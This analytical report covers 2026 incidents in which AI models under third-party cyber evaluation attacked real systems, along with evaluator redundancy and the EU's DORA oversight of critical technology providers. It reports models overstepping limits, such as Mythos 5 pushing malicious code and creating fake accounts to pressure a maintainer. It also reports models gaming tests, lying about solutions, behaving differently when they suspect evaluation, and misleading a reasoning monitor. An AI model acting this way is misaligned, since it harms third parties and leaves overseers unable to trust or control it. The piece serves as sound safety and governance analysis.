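For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked the firm whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that the firm could not "go into further details". If Irregular had notified all the relevant developers in late July, it already knew about Google. A week later it published its account, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for another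 five weeks, so the phrase "some of the relevant parties", used later in the account, was more accurate.

Irregular had a decent reason to keep quiet, because developers would soon stop showing it secret models if it publicized their embarrassments. It could have said that four developers were affected without naming them, but there are so few leading developers that the number would have pointed strongly to Google. Still, its silence left others without useful information. Irregular also works with governments, and an official reading Anthropic's report in August could not have known that a fourth developer's model had been through the same faulty set-up. Some of the suppliers that banks share would have had a legal duty to report an incident like this one.

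The public therefore learned what happened one developer at a time. In the letter about Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office questioned whether the company had adequate containment, monitoring and rules for running models with weaker safeguards. These were sensible questions for Meta, but its answers could not have revealed anything about Gemini.

### A careless supplier or reckless models

Constantin argues that the incidents are a matter of supplier management because they share one cause, a badly configured test environment. On this view, four developers separately losing control of four models would have been alarming news about what models can do. Irregular also sees nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour, and Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment. Anthropic mostly agreed at first, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than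 a model alignment failure".

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It edited the evidence its models had seen and reran them from chosen points in the transcripts. When the edits made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the preceding run, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and that the model had been reckless.

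Opus 4.7, by contrast, realised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The internal research model had looked best in July because it stopped of its own accord, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so the July result may have been luck.

Effort, a site hostile to the AI safety movement, rejects this and holds Anthropic and Irregular entirely responsible. It points out that in one of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package when told not to attack real systems. That is a fair criticism of the original prompts, which did not say which systems were off limits. But milder corrections did not stop the model, and Anthropic thinks a human in its place would probably have realised that the package was going onto the real internet. Mythos 5 had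 tried to find money for a phone number to register an email address, which would be a strange requirement in a simulation.

The British tests are better evidence about the models, because Irregular's mistake cannot explain the results. Nobody had left a connection open by accident, and the task prompt named the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not. The institute, UK AISI, still found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 again stood out, taking 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had not explained how the models could use the internet, and it says this may have contributed.

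Both readings are partly right. Irregular's fault exposed the models to real targets, and the models' conduct then affected how much harm they did. Gemini stopped when it identified its targets as real, while Opus 4.7 carried on. A better-behaved model would have been a second safeguard behind Irregular's set-up, and Anthropic had few others. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its security improvements that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

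More monitoring would not necessarily have helped, because two safeguards that look independent can fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

### Repairs, and clients who stayed

Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding manual review of what models do, setting up a team to challenge its own assumptions, and agreeing each test's set-up with clients in writing. It also plans to recheck invented names before every run, since someone may register a matching domain after the engineers design the test. Co-founder Omer Nevo told Calcalist, in *We still have a lot to improve*, that producing suitable tools required more research with the developers.

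Woodward complained that Irregular's account gave no dates, named no one responsible for the repairs, and offered no way for an outsider to check them. Woodward also doubted the plan to recheck domain names. The recheck is meant to catch domains that appear after a test is designed, but Irregular had said that its initial review missed this one. A second check gives the engineers another chance, but they may well miss the same obscure website if they search in the same places. Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely, but it still had no publication date in early November.

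Anthropic's new rules for evaluators are more specific. Cyber tests of its pre-release models should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before each evaluation. Before a run, the evaluator should have the model try to escape under close human supervision. The evaluator should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because several models in the incidents searched elsewhere when they could not reach their intended targets. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. During a run, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

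No developer has publicly dropped Irregular. OpenAI said in August that it looked forward to continuing the partnership, and Google helped Irregular change its testing. Nevo told Globes that the firm had lost no clients and that its relationships had grown stronger. He gave the interview before Google confirmed its incidents, but Google had known about them for weeks by then.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and had resumed them by 31 August, without saying whether Irregular was again among the testers. The pause also applied to any evaluator that had done nothing wrong, though Anthropic was also dealing with the British incident. A fault at one evaluator can therefore make others unavailable for a time, even if they have the staff and equipment to take over its work.

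Irregular's account of its clients' enthusiasm does not show why they have stayed loyal. They may trust the repairs, regard the mistake as partly their own, or know of few other firms that could run thousands of realistic attacks in three days.

### METR investigates two rivals

Both Anthropic and OpenAI asked METR to look into their incidents. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research are assessing how the models behaved in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets its employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic and METR can extend it.

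METR is an obvious choice because it already knows both companies. But choosing it means one nonprofit is collecting detailed records of how two competitors' models attacked real systems. Unlike the Irregular break-ins, METR's own two near-misses in 2026 were caused by outsiders. Attackers stole a key to public models, but the records METR is now collecting would be worth far more to a thief.

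## Whether a second evaluator catches what the first misses

Hiring a second evaluator helps more when its mistakes differ from the first's. If both overlook the same dangers, the developer pays for a second evaluation that doesn't catch what the first missed.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of n evaluators has a chance p of missing it. If their misses are independent, meaning that one evaluator's miss doesn't change the chance that another misses, the chance that they all miss it is pⁿ. For example, if p = 0.2 and n = 3 (invented figures), each evaluator misses the ability 20 per cent of the time, but all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

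Now suppose that a share β of the misses has a common cause, such as an error in a test that all the evaluators use. The chance that they all miss the danger is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that a common cause makes every evaluator miss the danger, and the second is the probability that they all miss it for separate reasons. If β = 0.3, the sum is 0.06 + 0.14³, or about 0.063, nearly eight times the probability for independent evaluators.

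| Evaluators | Chance that all miss, β = 0 | β = 0.15 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6.0% |

A second evaluator is well worth having even when β = 0.3, but a fourth adds almost nothing. Because the first term does not depend on n, no number of evaluators at that β can push the chance that they all miss a problem below 6 per cent. Two evaluators with half as much in common (β = 0.15) do slightly better than a hundred with β = 0.3.

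These figures assume that the developer acts if even one evaluator raises the alarm. If it followed the majority of three independent evaluators, it would miss the danger about 10 per cent of the time. But a developer that acts on every alarm will respond to more false alarms with three evaluators than with one.

### Four developers and one danger each

When several developers share an evaluator, it can become more likely that all their dangerous models are missed together. Suppose four developers each have one dangerous model, and p, the chance that an evaluator misses a given danger, is still 0.2. As with the ten banks and their cloud company, sharing does not change the average number of missed dangers, which is 0.8. With four independent evaluators, the chance that all four dangers are missed is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one in 625. With a shared evaluator, it could be as high as 0.2, or one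 in five, if the dangers are so alike that the evaluator catches either all of them or none.

In that extreme case, though, at least one danger goes undetected only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the four separate evaluators. On these numbers, sharing is safer if a single missed danger would be a catastrophe, and worse if governments and companies could cope with one dangerous model but not with four at once. If all four models have the same flaw, at least one of four separate evaluators will almost certainly find it. If somebody then tells the other three developers, they can look for the flaw in their own models.

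### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, a method called N-version programming. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Interest in the method has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

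Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of the idea in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

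Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Each shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching alone doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that different people make the same mistakes there. If so, a second evaluator may also miss the dangers that the first finds hardest to spot,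 which are the ones where help is most needed.

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who advocated the method, and three former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the program too small to allow much variety. They also said a later study at UCLA had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The later UCLA study used a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. It also counted identical faults, but a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults are different. The most persuasive part of the reply is that a NASA group, which included one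 of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion. Its study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's.

Voting still helped a great deal. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, and a group of three voting together failed on 0.004 per cent, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded that predictions based on independence may be far too optimistic, not that the method was useless. They did not know whether their result would hold for other programs, let alone for organisations testing AI.

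Measuring β for AI evaluators would be laborious. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability aircraft need. The problem is easier for evaluators because they are surely much less reliable than that. But on the table's figures, it would still take roughly 200 models with known dangers planted in them to distinguish two independent evaluators (4 per cent) from two with β = 0.3 (8 per cent).

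### Shared tests and working conditions

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways their spare parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different. For AI evaluators, a sensible place to start is with what they already share.

Some of what evaluators share is software. UK AISI has an evaluation toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it announced that it was releasing parts of the other software behind its tests. Sharing this code saves other evaluators a lot of work, and the more people read it, the more likely somebody is to find a bug. Until somebody does, a bug in the scoring would distort the results of every evaluator that used the code.

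Evaluators also share benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Research cited by Dave and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to settle on a few of them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. If a second evaluator runs the same benchmark, averaging the two results reduces the noise but not the bias. For example, leaked answers inflate a model's score whoever runs the benchmark. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Models beat human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its introduction, and a second evaluator adds no information by repeating questions that every model gets right.

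Developers impose some of the conditions that evaluators share. In July 2026, testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they sometimes got days with a model instead of weeks. They also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits kept them from running large evaluations. A second evaluator on those terms would have as little time as the first and would use up some of the same limit.

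Adding evaluators does not help if they all test a model too late. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so even ten evaluators testing the final version could not have prevented it. Apollo's point about timing is right, although it had a commercial interest in making it because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time.

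### AI graders that make the same mistakes

A large evaluation produces more text than people can read, so evaluators use AI models to grade some of it. Using several graders helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI graders and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean identical errors. This made the ten graders worth only about 3.5 independent ones. By the standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of graders and r is the correlation, even a thousand such graders would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

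In up to 28 per cent of the study's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. The errors overlapped even more among the most accurate leading models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Two evaluators that each pick the best available grader may therefore end up with graders that make the same mistakes.

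Switching to another kind of grader may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, a decision model, at scoring work against criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause might be similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria or a reluctance to give top marks, but the data were not enough to tell which. The overlap may differ when the graders are reading records of a cyberattack. Human reviewers remain a useful check, and they found that GPT-5.4 had passed some of METR's tests by exploiting flaws.

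### Models that recognise a test

A second evaluator can miss the same problem as the first if the model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

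The 96 per cent figure can't be used as β in the formula, because a model may suspect a test and behave normally anyway. Anthropic has a more relevant figure, from using tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the choices changed, or even whether they got better or worse.

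A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an exercise that tempted Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, to cheat. It cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice also found Fable 5.2 lying about its solutions. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, any evaluator whose tests are easy to recognise will overestimate how well such a model behaves.

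OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a bias in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. True and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

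A model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. A second evaluator can therefore help if its tests look different from the first's, because the model may guess a different purpose. A gap between the two sets of results would then show that something is wrong. Two evaluators with similar tests would probably get the same misleading results and take the agreement as confirmation.

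### Two investigations of one incident

An incident in July 2026 shows what a second investigation can add. During one of the UK AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published their findings on 23 October in AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

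XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both evaluators found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. Someone who read only one of the reports could easily have thought the question was settled. The disagreement was informative even though Anthropic was not a neutral evaluator of its own model.

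In the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also warn of a mistake that all evaluators could make, which is to dismiss an attack because the model wrote that nothing was real. They advise treating the attack as important evidence anyway. When they re-created the test in simulation, Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

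### What a shared evaluator does better

The institute had put models from several developers through the same situations, so it could see that Mythos 5 was unusually aggressive and that its faulty reasoning was not unique. If each developer had a different evaluator, a difference in results might only reflect a difference in tests. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, a bias that affects two models equally cancels out when you subtract one score from the other. A shared test can therefore rank models correctly even if it underestimates how dangerous they all are. But it will get the ranking wrong if, say, only one developer's training data contained the answers.

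A shared evaluator also gets more practice. A team that has tested models from five developers has seen models cheat on tests in more ways than a team that has tested models from only one. Splitting the experts between two organisations could make both worse. With β still at 0.3, two evaluators that each miss 40 per cent of dangers together miss about as many as one that misses 20 per cent. So a second evaluator is not worth creating if doing so doubles the miss rate of each, but it is if the rate rises much less than that.

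Difficult tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluator EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, using serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about the flaws, at up to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Two evaluators could each halve their costs by buying the flaws together, but then they would be running the same test.

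## How the European Union designates critical providers to finance

The European Union lets any number of financial firms use the same technology supplier, but it can supervise that supplier directly if enough of them come to depend on it. This power comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, trading venues and most other financial firms in the Union. Three EU agencies, the European Supervisory Authorities, run the designation procedure. One covers banking, one covers insurance and pensions, and one covers securities markets.

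### Registers of contracts

Under DORA, supervisors can see which technology providers each bank uses, information that no bank's managers have about their rivals. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and mark those that support a "critical or important function", which roughly means work whose interruption would seriously harm the firm's business or customers. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three authorities. If 480 banks in eleven countries ran their ledgers on the same software, the authorities could see this in the combined registers.

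A bank may have no contract with the data centre that its software supplier rents, so the authorities also assess subcontractors and can designate them. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), exempt suppliers include financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own group, and providers that work in a single member state for firms there. Systems that central banks already oversee, such as the payment-messaging network SWIFT, are also exempt.

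### Eleven tests and an invented provider

Article 31 of DORA gives four criteria for designation: the harm a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that rely on the provider, their reliance on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it is to replace. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these into eleven tests. The authorities first use six numerical tests to narrow the list of providers, then apply the other five, which require judgement.

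Imagine a company called Brackwater, with 300 staff, whose software keeps the ledgers of 480 banks. Suppose, for round numbers, that the Union has 4,000 banks with €30 trillion in assets.

| What the authorities count | Threshold | Brackwater |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in one category that use the provider for critical or important functions | 10% of the category | 480 of 4,000 banks (12%) |
| Those firms' assets | 10% of the category's assets | €4.5 trillion of €30 trillion (15%) |
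| Systemically important banks among its customers | One global bank, or three others, or one other with an importance score above 3,000 | One bank with a score of 3,400 |
| Other systemic firms among its customers | One securities depository, clearing house, trading venue or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds | One securities depository |
| Firms with no alternative provider that has enough capacity | 10% of the category | 200 of 4,000 banks (5%) |
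| Firms that would find it highly difficult to move | 10% of the category | 420 of 4,000 banks (10.5%) |

Brackwater passes. It falls below the threshold for the number of banks with no alternative, but a provider needs to meet only one of the last two thresholds. Its staff numbers and revenue do not affect the result.

Brackwater only narrowly meets the threshold, however. If only 390 banks would find it highly difficult to move, the share would be 9.75 per cent and Brackwater would not be designated, even though those banks make up more than four fifths of its customers. This is because the authorities divide by all the banks in the Union, not by Brackwater's customers. A provider used by 12 per cent of banks meets the threshold only if five sixths of those banks would find it highly difficult to move, while a provider used by half of all banks needs only a fifth.

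The thresholds have other odd effects. A company that served only the five largest banks might support 40 per cent of the sector's assets but would fail the test for banks, because five banks out of 4,000 is far below 10 per cent. In a category with twenty members, such as some kinds of market infrastructure, two customers would be enough. And because a provider must pass the tests for both banks and other systemic firms, the wording would exclude a company that served every bank in Europe and nobody else, though few companies are likely to be that specialised.

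The authorities count firms that have no alternative provider with the capacity they need, but the formula does not specify whether the alternative must be able to take on all of the current provider's customers at once. If a rival could take on any one of Brackwater's 480 customers, but not all of them in the same month, each bank might report that it had an alternative.

The remaining five tests cover how badly customers would suffer if the service stopped, whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors for many of its services, how much its systemic customers depend on one another, how critical the service is to customers' activities, and whether real alternatives exist. Brackwater could still avoid designation on these tests. For example, if all its banks could work for two weeks from a nightly copy of the ledger, the authorities might reasonably decide that an outage would cause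 only minor disruption.

### From notice to lead overseer

When the authorities consider a provider critical, they notify it, and it has six weeks to object in a reasoned statement. Brackwater might show that 40 of the 420 banks have already begun moving to a competitor, which would reduce the share to 9.5 per cent if the authorities accepted it. The authorities' Joint Committee makes the final decision, acting on a recommendation from the Oversight Forum, a body of senior supervisors from across the Union. Oversight starts within a month of the provider being notified of that decision, according to the law's text in Advisera's *Article 31*, and the provider has to tell its financial customers about its new status.

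One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer for each designated provider. The choice depends on the assets of the provider's customers. If Brackwater's bank customers hold €4.5 trillion and its insurance customers hold €1 trillion, the European Banking Authority takes the lead, however many insurers there are. This outcome is common because banks have such large balance sheets. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the banking authority became lead overseer for every provider in the first round.

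The three authorities have merged their oversight staff into a single directorate, so the choice of lead matters less. The directorate forms an examination team for each provider and adds experts from national supervisors. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the authorities' own oversight staff at about 30, fewer than two for each designated provider. The authorities will need the national experts, since some providers have hundreds of thousands of employees.

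### The first list

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first designations on 18 November 2025. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 names and no scores. The groups below are approximate, since a company like IBM sells software, consulting and cloud computing.

| Main business | Designated providers |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
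| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecoms and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Consulting and outsourced technology | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Software and mixed services | IBM, SAP |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |

The list mostly confirmed what the industry expected, according to A-Team Insight. All 19 providers are large companies or parts of large groups. The thresholds favour providers with many financial customers, and a company that supplies a tenth of all the firms in a category is usually large. But size alone doesn't explain the choices, since the list omits technology giants with few financial customers and includes Bloomberg, which is a fraction of Microsoft's size.

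The list also shows that having competitors does not make a provider easy to replace. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing, so a bank signing its first contract can choose from at least four companies. Once it has built its systems around one of them, it may have no affordable way to move. Under the thresholds, difficulty of moving is enough for a provider to count as hard to replace, even if alternatives exist.

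The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *DORA* (2025) that other providers arguably met the criteria but were left off the list. It cites a global outage on the day the list was published, which showed how much financial services depend on companies further down the supply chain. The firm suggests that overseers may be able to monitor some of those companies indirectly by examining how the 19 designated providers manage their subcontractors.

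### What the overseers can demand

The overseers draw up a yearly plan for each provider, based on the risks they think it poses. They meet its managers, read its audit and security reports, and follow up earlier findings. They can ask for more information after an unexpected event such as an outage. The provider must comply with a request made "by decision". It can decline a "simple" request, but if it answers, it must not mislead them.

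In a general investigation, the overseers can examine records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, ask for telephone and data-traffic records, and interview anyone else who consents. In an inspection, they may enter the provider's offices and data centres, examine its systems, and seal rooms or records while they work. They normally give notice, but can arrive unannounced in an emergency or if a warning would spoil the inspection.

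A provider that refuses to cooperate faces periodic penalties. Under Article 35, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reprints, these can reach 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company that sells €10 billion of services a year would owe at most about €274,000 a day, or roughly €50 million over six months, which is half a per cent of its annual sales. A very large provider could therefore afford to keep refusing if the information were embarrassing enough, though it would still face publicity and questions from its customers' supervisors about what it was withholding.

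After an investigation or inspection, the overseers have three months to issue recommendations. They might ask the provider to install security updates faster or to avoid using a particular subcontractor. The provider sees a draft and has 30 days to explain how the change would affect its other customers, because a cloud company that alters its systems for banks may also alter them for hospitals and shops. Once the overseers adopt the recommendation, the provider has 60 days to accept it or give reasons for refusing. Simple repairs may take three to six months and complicated ones up to two years.

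The recommendations are not binding. If a provider refuses to follow them and the overseers find its reasons unconvincing, they must publicly name the provider and describe what it has failed to do. National supervisors can then warn the banks that use it. As a last resort, the supervisors can order a bank to suspend the service or end the contract, so the binding order goes to the bank rather than the provider.

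The authorities charge the providers fees that cover the full cost of the oversight, and they base each provider's share on its turnover.

### Beyond the Union's borders

Ten of the 19 providers belong to American groups, and others have parent companies in Britain, India and Japan. DORA requires critical providers from outside the Union to have a subsidiary inside it, with enough staff, money and authority to respond to the overseers. But the people who understand a cloud company's most important systems may work outside the Union, in Seattle for example.

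The overseers can inspect premises abroad only if the inspection is necessary, it concerns services to financial firms in the Union, the provider consents, and the foreign authority does not object. If they cannot inspect, they must decide from the facts and documents they have and take the missing inspection into account in their recommendations. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the authorities' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some of the providers' European subsidiaries.

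A provider that withheld consent would take a commercial risk, since European banks would learn that their supervisors lacked full information. Agreements with foreign regulators can also help. In January 2026 the authorities signed one with their British counterparts, who have a separate regime for critical providers.

### The first year

DORA calls for a new list every year, but the 19 designations made in 2025 were still current at the start of December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) describes a conference in Paris on 2 December where officials said they expected to designate specialist AI developers eventually, because banks increasingly rely on their models. They gave no timetable and announced no new designations.

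Oversight has been running for less than a year. The authorities set up the examination teams by the end of 2025, drafted plans for 2026, and arranged to collect the first fees in 2026. They have not published findings about any individual provider, and for most providers they may never do so, because the recommendations are confidential. National supervisors receive the recommendations and banks hear about the risks, but the public learns of a problem only if a provider refuses to fix it and gives poor reasons. If no provider is publicly named for a year, that could mean that the providers are cooperating or that the overseers have hardly started.

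DORA has produced better evidence on the size of the problem. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). About 29 per cent began with a failure at an outside provider, and only about 10 per cent were cybersecurity incidents, according to Chambers' *ESAs publish first annual report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA*. Firms therefore reported nearly a thousand supplier failures, but the actual number is probably far lower, because each firm affected by a shared provider's outage may report its own incident. The figures are a useful baseline, but they cannot be used to judge whether oversight works, because they cover the year before it fully began.

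### What each firm must check before it signs

Banks remain responsible for their suppliers even when those suppliers are under direct oversight. DORA requires firms to prepare for leaving a supplier and to test their own defences. Under Article 29, they must also consider concentration before they sign a contract that supports a critical or important function.

A firm has to consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether the contract would add to others it already has with the same provider or a closely connected one. It then weighs the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as splitting the work between providers. If the provider may use subcontractors, the firm also has to consider whether it could still monitor a long chain of them, and what would happen to its data if the provider went bankrupt.

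Suppose a bank already uses Brackwater for its ledger and wants to buy payment software from Brackwater's sister company. The price is good and the two products work well together. Article 29 requires the bank to recognise that a single corporate failure could then stop both its ledger and its payments, but the bank may still buy the software if it can justify the choice.

This rule is sensible for managing one bank's reliance on a provider, but it does little about the whole sector's reliance, because no bank has to find out which providers its rivals are contracting with. The authorities could later see from the registers that many banks use the same provider, but Article 29 gives them no power to stop another bank from choosing Brackwater.

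DORA is also limited to technology. On 18 September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines on how banks should manage the risks from their other suppliers, again because many banks rely on the same few, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

### Whether designation helps the incumbents

Critics of designation worry that it will act as a quality mark. A cautious bank choosing between a supervised provider and an unsupervised newcomer may well pick the supervised one, if only because that choice is easier to defend afterwards. The provider would then win more customers because it already had so many, which would increase concentration.

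The providers' reactions lend this some support. LSEG and Google Cloud both welcomed their designation, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *EU designates 19 critical tech providers under DORA*. Companies often greet new regulation politely, so this alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that some companies seem to want supervision before it is imposed. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated in Paris that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The law allows a provider that is not on the list to pay a fixed fee and ask the authorities to assess it within six months.

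That route will not help most newcomers, however, because the assessment covers whether a provider is critical, not how well it is run. A promising company with six customers would not qualify. If banks do treat designation as a mark of quality, small competitors will not be able to earn it.

Morgan Lewis expects designated providers to use their status in negotiations. A bank normally wants the right to audit its supplier, and a provider may reply that direct supervision should already give the bank some assurance. If banks accept this argument, a single check by the authorities could replace many separate checks on the provider, and every bank would then miss anything the examination team overlooked.

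There are good replies to the quality-mark objection. Designation means that a provider's failure would be dangerous, not that it is unlikely, and no provider has to pass an examination to be designated. Banks remain fully responsible for their suppliers, so a bank that cited the list as proof of quality would not satisfy its supervisor. Designated providers also bear costs that their smaller competitors avoid, including fees and staff to deal with the overseers.

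Which effect is stronger depends on how banks behave, and a single year is too short to tell. The registers should eventually show whether designated providers gain customers faster than similar companies just below the thresholds. If they do, the critics will have a strong case. For now, a modest advantage for incumbents seems likely, because purchasing managers are rarely blamed for choosing a company that the authorities inspect.

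### Whether non-binding advice is enough

Defenders of DORA can argue that regulators who can only make recommendations still put pressure on a cloud company through its customers, even if the company has more revenue than some member states. Few providers would want the authorities to announce that they had ignored a security warning, and fewer still would want supervisors to tell hundreds of banks to stop using them.

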